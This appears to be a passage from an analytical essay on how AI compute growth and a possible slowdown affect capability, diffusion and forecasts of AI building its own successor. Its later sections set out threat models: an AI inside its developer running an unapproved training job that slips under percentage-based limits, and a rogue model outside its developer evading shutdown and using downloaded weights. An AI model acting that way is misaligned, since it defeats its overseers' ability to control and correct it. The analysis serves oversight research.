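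The same plans suggest that growth in computing power at the largest site may slow. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would rise from 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 to about 6.5 million by January 2028. But the largest site Epoch AI lists for that date, Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, which implies doubling about every ten months. This is weak evidence because companies may announce larger sites or finish planned ones early, and they can also spread a training run over several sites.

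Fast construction so far does not refute the argument about delays, because developers have only needed data centres and power plants. The longest delays come when investment reaches around $300 billion and requires new chip plants, and no developer has yet invested that much in its own compute.

### How much a slowdown would delay progress

*Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI capability. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take skilled people. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model time horizon as depending on training compute and algorithms, with better algorithms coming from more compute spent on research. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between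 2019 and 2025. From the model and these steady rates, they derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

If compute doubles each year instead of growing fivefold, its logarithmic growth rate falls to 43% of what it was (ln 2 / ln 5). Time horizons that had been doubling every seven months would then double about every 16 months. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker find that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

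The delay is so long partly because the model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. If AI researchers could improve algorithms quickly without more compute, slower compute growth would matter much less. The forecast also calls for caution because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen faster since reasoning models appeared. If progress were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have sped up at the same time, and nobody has shown that it did. But Cunningham and colleagues note that past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, so a slowdown would probably affect algorithms to some extent.

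### Wider access and higher performance

Cheaper training helps both small and large developers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. One of their examples is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance over time. Large investors benefit from this too, so they usually discover new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

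Pilz and colleagues keep every budget constant for simplicity, but they note that large investors have increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. Two scenarios that differ only in how fast the largest runs grow show how much this matters. Both use the earlier rates, with algorithms improving by a factor of 3 each year for everyone and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.4, so a fixed budget buys 4.2 times as much effective compute each year.

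| | Largest runs grow 5 times a year | Largest runs grow 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in the leaders' effective compute | 15 times | 6 times |
| Annual growth for a fixed budget | 4.2 times | 4.2 times |
| Factor by which the fixed budget falls behind each year | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| The same over five years | About 580 | About 6 |

The two scenarios differ less in capability than in compute. By the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, compute growth of 3.6 times a year adds about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Growth of 1.4 times a year adds a little over 2 points. In both scenarios, capability at a fixed compute budget also rises by about 9 points a year.

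Assuming that everyone gains equally from better algorithms understates how quickly a small, fixed budget falls behind. Gundlach and colleagues found that methods improve by a factor of 2.5 a year for large runs and 1.5 for small ones. At those rates, the fixed budget would fall behind by a factor of about 6 a year in the first scenario and 2.4 in the second.

A slowdown might also reduce algorithmic progress. If its exponential growth rate fell to 43% of its former level, as compute's would, algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 3. The gap would still widen by a factor of 1.4 a year, but the cost of a capability would take almost eight years to fall from $500 million today to $1 million, instead of a little over four.

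### A model inside its developer

An unapproved training job that takes a constant share of a company's chips grows with the company's compute. The earlier example was a 10^24 FLOP job on about 0.06% of OpenAI's computing power. If the company's compute quadruples every year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective compute from that share grows 12-fold each year. After two and a half years, the job could train a model as capable as Grok 4. If the company's compute only doubled every year, this would take three and a half years.

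Such a model would be obsolete by then, and the AI that trained it would probably be far more capable already. The calculation matters more for post-training, where the extra compute could go into changing an existing leading model. A rule that ignores jobs below a fixed percentage of the cluster would let through larger and larger runs as the cluster grows. A limit in FLOP would avoid this problem but would still not account for better algorithms.

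Rapid growth has the opposite effect on the largest runs. If they keep growing faster than the company's total compute, each new run takes a larger share of the chips, which gives other teams and executives more reason to question it. This supports premise 4 for full-scale successor training.

Companies are also buying chips that suit running models better than training them. Epoch AI finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because running agents depends heavily on memory and connections between chips. It also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents on leading models at once. Developers will therefore have many more AI researchers per unit of experimental compute. How much this helps will depend on how far extra research labour can replace experiments.

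### A model outside its developer

For a rogue model, the access effect is the same in both scenarios, because its budget buys 4.2 times as much effective compute each year whatever the leaders do. By the time $1 million buys what $500 million buys today, the leaders' advantage over a $1 million budget would have grown from a factor of 500 to about 124,000 in the fast scenario and 2,300 in the slow one.

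The size of this gap matters because the rogue model has to compete for customers and avoid the people trying to shut it down. To stay the same distance behind the leaders, it would have to multiply its training budget by 3.6 each year in the fast scenario but only by 1.4 in the slow one. A slowdown would therefore leave the strongest models less capable than they would otherwise be, but it would also help a rogue model keep up with them.

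Pilz and colleagues describe cases in which a lead matters more or less than its size suggests. In some tasks, further improvement stops being useful, so those who are behind can catch up. A rogue model that earned its money from such routine work would not necessarily lose its customers to a stronger competitor. In a direct contest, however, even a small lead can decide the outcome. Hiding from investigators who use AI is close to such a contest, so the investigators would benefit from having a much stronger model than the rogue one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers use their stronger models for defence, though they warn that some capabilities may favour the attacker even when the defender has the stronger model.

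The two scenarios assume that the rogue model does all its own training. If it can download weights, it also benefits from other developers' spending on training. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that regulating large users of compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". That time is short if someone publishes the weights.

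### Forecasts of AI that builds its successor

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. Training a successor autonomously is the strongest form of what the argument from compute rules out.

A compute slowdown is unlikely to determine whether Clark's forecast comes true. Very large data centres take two to three years to build, so much of the compute that developers will use in 2028 is already under construction or planned. The successor also doesn't need to be larger than its predecessor, since better methods could improve it at the same size. The forecast requires an AI that can do the work and a developer willing to let it decide how to use an enormous amount of compute. OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 requires giving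 the AI much less control, because people could still approve each large run.

Some recent evidence about what AI systems can do supports the sceptics. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The finding by Cunningham and colleagues that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is weaker support for their view. That finding holds training compute constant, so even if it is right, more chips could speed up progress. An AI could also train its successor without making progress accelerate.

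Other sceptical forecasts concern a different event. In a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute defined it as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could train a successor without meeting that standard. The experts may also disagree about compute, so evidence of a slowdown in chips would not show whether their median forecast was right.

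Compute could still affect Clark's forecast by changing how much computing capacity executives would have to entrust to the AI. On the fivefold trend, a run at the end of 2028 could need every chip the company has, and executives would then be handing all of them to the AI for nearly five months. They would find it much easier to delegate a smaller run, so slower growth in the largest runs might make autonomous successor training more likely.
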